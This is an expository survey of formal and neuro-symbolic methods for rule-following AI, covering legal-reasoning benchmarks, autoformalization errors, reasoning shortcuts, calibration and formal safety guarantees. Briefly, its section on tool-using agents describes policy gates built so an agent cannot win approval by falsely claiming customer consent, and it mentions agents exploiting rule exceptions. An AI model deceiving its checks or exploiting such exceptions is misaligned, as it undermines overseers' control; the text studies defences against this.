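Much larger tests exist for legal rules, where an official answer is available. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks, of which 5,314 are yes-or-no questions about US state housing law. The other tasks are to calculate 100 federal tax bills and 300 airline baggage fees, judge 276 claims about tax, and determine the outcomes of 242 immigration appeals. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let a Prolog system compute the answer.

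The main results come from 251 hard questions. Each cell in the table lists the scores for direct answers, Prolog without worked examples, and Prolog with worked examples, in that order. The columns for tax bills and baggage fees show the percentage correct. The other columns show macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages performance on the two possible answers.

| Model | Tax bills | Baggage fees | Tax claims | Immigration | Housing |
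|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19 / 7 / 24 | 7 / 2 / 42 | 30 / 41 / 39 | 51 / 56 / 53 | 20 / 45 / 47 |
| o3 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 53 / 49 / 49 | 21 / 40 / 43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 72 / 66 / 61 | 18 / 41 / 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 28 / 17 | 30 / 3 / 78 | 26 / 16 / 24 | 58 / 52 / 38 | 17 / 33 / 41 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 / 10 / 9 | 1 / 0 / 43 | 68 / 53 / 49 | 52 / 43 / 38 | 25 / 40 / 37 |
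| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 / 22 / 22 | 6 / 6 / 86 | 70 / 44 / 29 | 7 / 63 / 63 | 32 / 45 / 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 / 1 / 3 | 18 / 1 / 28 | 61 / 17 / 45 | 46 / 33 / 32 | 30 / 46 / 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 / 9 / 1 | 13 / 5 / 23 | 67 / 27 / 38 | 53 / 36 / 24 | 26 / 44 / 39 |

Prolog with examples scored higher than direct answers on baggage fees for every model, sometimes by a very large margin. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so a correct example may already contain much of the translation. Prolog also scored higher on housing law for every model, but no model reached 50, which is about what guessing would score if "yes" and "no" were equally common. On tax claims, direct answers scored higher for seven of the eight models.

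The choice of questions was somewhat unfair to Prolog. To find hard ones, the researchers had three models write Prolog programs for every task, and counted a task as potentially hard if any attempt failed. They didn't also look for tasks on which direct answers failed. The samples are also small. With 35 tax bills, for instance, the margin of error is often about 15 points either way. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

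Many of the Prolog programs ran without an error message but returned a wrong answer, so the solver had no error to send back. Dou and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax bills without examples, about half came from getting the facts wrong, such as a person's filing status.

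A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the statute with software tools instead of reading it all at once. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax bills and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, but a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. The models didn't have to write Prolog for this, so much of the difficulty, at least for the stronger ones, was probably in finding and applying the right provisions.

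### Valid proofs of the wrong rule

Computers now check very large formal proofs written by AI. Such a check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statements, but it can't show that those statements match what people meant by the original moral rule.

Even mathematicians have this problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses three formal versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. The proof checker Lean accepts all three as well-formed. One is faithful, and one is false because it doesn't exclude the empty set. The third reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it only requires that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point can serve as its own answer, so a computer can prove it and check the proof even though it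 differs from the intended theorem.

A reader can check one theorem against its formal version fairly easily, but legal and moral codes are harder to check because they contain many rules and each new case needs its own translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests an automatic check on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If a solver finds that the two formal versions differ, the language model looks for the faulty step and repairs it. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the translation and repair for the traffic rules, the share of rules whose two formal versions matched rose from 45% to 85%.

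Matching translations can both be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second translation will lack it too. The bad rule from the care home would probably pass the check, since "help a fallen resident who has consented" is easy to translate back and forth. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. The model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the check and 29% of those that failed. It makes mistakes in this comparison, but the check clearly catches only some of the translation errors.

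The English back-translation may be most useful to a person. A care home manager who read "help a fallen resident who has consented" would see the mistake at once, without knowing any logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) similarly has a model write a short explanation that links each traffic rule to its Prolog version. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematical statements with their formal versions phrase by phrase. Applied to the care home rule, this comparison would show that "unless the resident has fallen" has no counterpart in the formula.

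Some gaps arise because the original text leaves something unsaid, not because the translation is wrong. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 contract examples by strict logic and found that 71 conclusions previously labelled as following from the contract needed an extra assumption. Their annotators disagreed about 19% of the labels. Some language models filled such gaps with assumptions that the contract didn't support. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver should instead find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and a lawyer should decide whether to accept them.

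This would work well for "the robot can't help without going in", which anyone at the care home could confirm. It would be harder for the feverish patient, where the missing assumption is a moral claim about when doctors may override a refusal. People who agree that one should respect autonomy may mean different things by it, so there may be no single correct translation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* gives a language model even more freedom. The model extracts dilemmas from a text and writes both competing duties as formulas, with instructions to make them incompatible where possible. Z3 can confirm that the formulas conflict, but the conflict may come from the translation rather than the text.

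### Rules for agents that use software

Other recent systems apply formal rules to language-model agents that use software tools, such as booking or payment programs. Most of the rules are company policies rather than moral principles, but a rule such as "get the customer's consent before cancelling anything" could be either.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out and enforces rules while the plan runs. For every tool call in the plan, the program Dafny must prove that the call's conditions will hold, whichever branch the plan takes. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck. *Soteria* records each call and where each value came from, so that it can enforce rules about the order of actions or the source of information.

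*NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that works much like a shield. It compares each tool call with rules derived from a written policy and allows or blocks the call within microseconds. The gate uses only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never the agent's own claims, so an agent can't get a call approved by asserting that the customer has agreed.

Both kinds of check depend on the rules being right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses a language model to translate policies into the logic language Datalog, states that its guarantees hold only as far as the formal policy is accurate. It therefore recommends confirming, before anyone uses the policy, that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text.

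*NOMOS* describes a translation that attached a confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. Customers would soon complain about this mistake. If the translation had instead left the tool that cancels flights out of the requirement, the gate would have let every cancellation through without an error message.

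## How far readable rules explain and protect the whole system

A gate that checks flight cancellations can read its facts from a booking system. The care home's robot has no such record of Mr. Novak's fall, so a learned model must ground the symbol "fallen" in a camera image. If the model misclassifies the image, even a sound and correctly translated rule can lead to the wrong action. Every hybrid whose symbols come from a learned model has this weakness.

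### A detector that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a rule requires a delivery robot to stop for any person in its path, and the robot's sensor system detects 99% of such people. If the errors are independent, the chance that it detects all of the next 100 people is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore about 63%, even if the rule is sound.

Real errors tend to come in clusters. Suppose that the detector misses everyone on the 1% of evenings with thick fog and notices everyone on the others. If the robot meets all 100 people on one evening, the detector has a 1% chance of missing all of them and otherwise misses none. The average is one miss, the same as if the detector had an independent 1% chance of missing each person, so a test that measures only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

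Correlated errors also make backups less useful. If two detectors each miss 1% of people independently, both miss the same person one time in 10,000. If half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as dark clothing, both miss the same person about one time in 200. Looking again a moment later doesn't help much either, because the cause is still present.

False alarms matter too, especially when a rule has an exception for emergencies. Suppose a person is in danger in one out of 1,000 scenes, and the detector raises the alarm in 99% of those scenes and in 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real, so if a robot may enter the cycle lane when someone is in danger, most of the alarms that lead it to do so would be false.

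### Right answers from the wrong symbols

In these examples, the symbol is assumed to mean what its name suggests. That assumption fails for the driving network that represents pedestrians as red lights. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers that obey the rules but its symbols have the wrong meanings. It can happen because developers usually train such systems only on the correct final answers, since labelling every symbol in every image would be expensive.

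In the standard toy example, a network assigns a number to each picture of a handwritten digit, and a fixed rule adds the numbers. Suppose the training data contain only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5.

| Picture | Intended number | One possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The network can assign any number from 0 to 9 to the picture of a 4, which fixes the number for the 5, and any number from 0 to 5 to the picture of a 3, which fixes the number for the 2. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 assignments that get both sums right, only one of which is intended.

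More formally, let g be the true symbols in a scene, β(g) the answer that the rules derive from them, and α the function that turns true symbols into the network's symbols. There is a shortcut if α changes at least one symbol and yet

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, an early formal treatment from 2023, defines a shortcut probabilistically as a model that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true symbols.

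Four things determine whether shortcuts exist:

- **The rules.** If c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives a different answer for each combination, so correct answers require correct symbols. The rule "c₁ or c₂" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations.
- **The training data.** Adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only the intended assignment of digits. But no amount of data on when to stop can separate pedestrians from red lights if the rule treats them identically.
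- **The training objective.** If the network must also redraw each picture from its number, it can't use one number for two different digits. It can still learn the shortcut in the table, which uses four different numbers.
- **The network.** A network that looks at both digits together can swap left and right without changing the sum. One that processes each picture separately can't.

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if only the final answers matter and the task stays the same. But ethical rules often change with the task, and their exceptions depend on distinctions that the original task may not have needed. A robot trained only to stop for obstacles can do so without learning to tell a fallen person from a fallen coat.

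### Finding and removing shortcuts

Good test scores can't reveal a shortcut, so researchers have looked for ways to check the rules themselves. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) wrote a program that searches for alternative meanings before anyone trains a network. In each of two driving tasks with 21 network outputs, it reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in about half a second, so there may be more. They used only two to eight invented examples for each of these tasks, so a full training set might rule out many of the alternatives.

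The repair method fixes the meaning of one output at a time until no alternative remains. It worked on one of the driving tasks, but only after all 21 meanings had been fixed, so it saved little or no effort. On the other, it had not succeeded after 100 rounds. This is puzzling because fixing all 21 meanings should by definition leave only the intended meanings.

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of the two digits as well as the sum. They say this leaves only the intended assignment, but it leaves four, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 2 and 3 likewise leaves both answers unchanged. Also asking whether the first digit is larger would eliminate the three unintended assignments.

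Labelling a few examples can greatly improve the symbols a network learns. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) build a "prototype" of each symbol by averaging the network's internal representations of its labelled images. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog, an existing system, improved its F1 score for symbols from 0.04 to 0.96 on an addition task. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

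On real dashcam images, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, even with 126 images labelled with all 21 symbols, and the reported spread of the scores was larger than this gain. The method requires the network to represent images of the same thing similarly, which is much easier with digits than with reasons for braking. A carefully ranked set of norms would be of very little use to an agent that relied on symbols with a score of 0.16.

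Newer work offers other remedies. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled image per digit to settle which meaning is correct. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses background knowledge of how concepts relate to favour some meanings over others. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) reduce shortcuts by changing how the system encodes its rules and constraints.

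### Confidence and the judgement of risk

A wrong symbol would do less damage if the network gave it a low probability, because the robot could then slow down or ask for help. But networks with shortcuts are often very confident. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace part of the problem to the common simplification of treating the symbols in an image as independent of one another. They prove that, under this assumption, common training objectives push the network towards overconfidence.

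In the driving example, suppose that the network has evidence that the car should stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. It should give each possibility a probability of 50% and rule out "neither". But if it treats the two symbols as independent and gives each a probability of 50%, "neither" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The rules then give "go" a probability of 25%, which training penalises. The network can avoid the penalty by giving one symbol a probability of 100%, even if it is the wrong one. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proved that networks that assume independence can never represent uncertainty about some combinations of symbols.

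A well-calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often events occur, so events it gives a 3% probability happen 3% of the time. Poor calibration can reverse a judgement of risk. Suppose a robot gives hitting a person a harm score of 100 and an unnecessary stop a score of 1, so it should stop if the chance of a person in its path is above 1%. Its detector reports a 0.1% chance in scenes where a person is present 3% of the time. The robot calculates an expected harm of 0.1 for driving on, so it drives on, but the true figure is 3. A probabilistic shield using the same detector would treat driving on as 99.9% safe. Every step of the arithmetic would be correct and readable, but in 1,000 such scenes the robot would drive at about 30 people, when the detector's estimate implies one.

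One remedy is to train several networks to give the same correct answers using different symbols. If one network detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, their average is uncertain, so a person knows not to trust that symbol. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) achieves a similar effect with a single network that doesn't treat the symbols as independent. Both methods make it easier to decide which symbols need labels, but neither removes the shortcut.

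In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) replace the single best guess with a set of plausible ones, such as "pedestrian or red light". They measure the network's errors on labelled examples, then make the sets large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 95%. They also remove any combination of symbols and answers that contradicts the rules.

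The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the labelled ones, so it may not hold in another city. It also holds only on average. If 90% of scenes are in daylight and the sets are always right in those, they can be wrong half the time at night and still be right 95% of the time overall. In the basic version, covering 21 symbols at once with a 5% error rate allows only about 0.24% for each, which makes the sets larger. The method also needs examples with labelled symbols, which are often missing in the situations where shortcuts arise.

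### Noticing the facts that matter

A language model can supply symbols from text, such as a care home's daily log. To do so, it has to pick out the one line about Mr. Novak being on the floor from notes about meals and laundry. Few studies test this ability. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information. Almost all the others used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant facts.

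*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on two kinds of scenario. The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, and 590 online participants who were not experts in ethics judged pairs of answers. Four of the six models did better than lay people at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded words. On these, three models did worse than lay people and the other three were not significantly different.

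The differences are modest. The results imply that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The other two models that did worse than lay people in the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, would be preferred about 45% and 47% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, which may mean that they aren't better at this task or that lay assessors don't recognise when they are.

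The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models fell behind in the second. The irrelevant detail might explain that, or the models might have seen the published scenarios in training. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

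Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Seth Lazar co-wrote all three papers.) They took dilemmas for which people had listed the points a good moral analysis should cover, and asked newer models to write their own lists. Across 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 83.6% to 89.0% of the human points. The same models' ordinary answers had covered only about 70%, so testing models by asking for an analysis seems to underestimate what they know.

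But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81.2% on the same test, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.4%. A long list of general considerations may therefore cover most of the human points without much attention to the case. The dilemmas were also carefully prepared, and Zhu and Lazar accept that models might still fail in messier settings. They cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

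The two results are compatible, because a model may correctly classify a fall as morally relevant and still fail to detect one in a long log. Detection is the important ability for a hybrid, because the solver already has a rule about falls and needs as input only the fact that one has happened.

### What a readable rule explains

When the care home's robot goes into Mr. Novak's room, it can give the solver's derivation as its reason. The derivation correctly explains how the solver got from the symbols to the verdict, but not why the network classified him as having fallen. If the network had misclassified a coat as a person, the derivation would be identical.

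With a shortcut, the explanation can be false even though the action is right. A car that stops for a pedestrian might report that it stopped for a red light. Passengers who can see the road will notice the mistake, which the correct stop would have hidden without the readable symbol. An investigator who has only the car's log would probably believe the report. So designers should store the camera image with the symbols, and preferably mark the part of the image that most influenced each symbol, so that an investigator can easily see if the mark for "red light" is on a pedestrian.

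People don't necessarily use such information well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The model had no ethical rules, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason to test explanations by how many errors people catch with them rather than by how clear people find them. Tests of a hybrid should include cases where the rules are right but a symbol they use is wrong.

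Readable rules can also make a system less accurate, as they did for Delphi Hybrid on ordinary cases. That loss may be acceptable when people can correct the rules, but correcting a rule doesn't fix errors in the symbols it relies on. If the robot keeps failing to detect people on the floor, raising the priority of "help anyone who has fallen" won't make it help them.

### What a formal guarantee covers

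Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general way to prove that an AI system is safe. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

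This approach is much more ambitious than the proofs about early robots, which covered only how a program ranked its predictions. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can examine them one by one. The specification may contain a mistranslated rule, or an exception that an agent can exploit through norm avoidance. The world model may be incomplete or inaccurate.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the world model is the main obstacle, because proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and for the most serious threats nobody can build an accurate enough model or collect the data it would need. Supporters of formal verification can reply that a world model can include uncertainty instead of being exact. A proof can then put an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

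That reply is reasonable, but the limit still depends on the model. If p is the proven limit and q is the chance that the real situation falls outside the model's assumptions, then

probability of harm ≤ p + q

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its assumptions are wrong. The overall limit is then about one in 1,000, and a better proof would hardly change it. Dickson's objection therefore seems strongest for systems that act freely in the world. For a gate that checks entries in a company's own database, the chance that the assumptions are wrong can be very small.

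Learned symbols can make q large without anyone noticing. Marconato and colleagues describe tools that check properties such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". These tools can't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so they use a trained network to recognize one. If that network has learned a different meaning, the tool's proof may be valid but apply to something other than pedestrians.

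A proof about the rules should therefore come with a measured error rate for the symbols. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss. These must resemble the encounters the robot will face, including encounters in fog.
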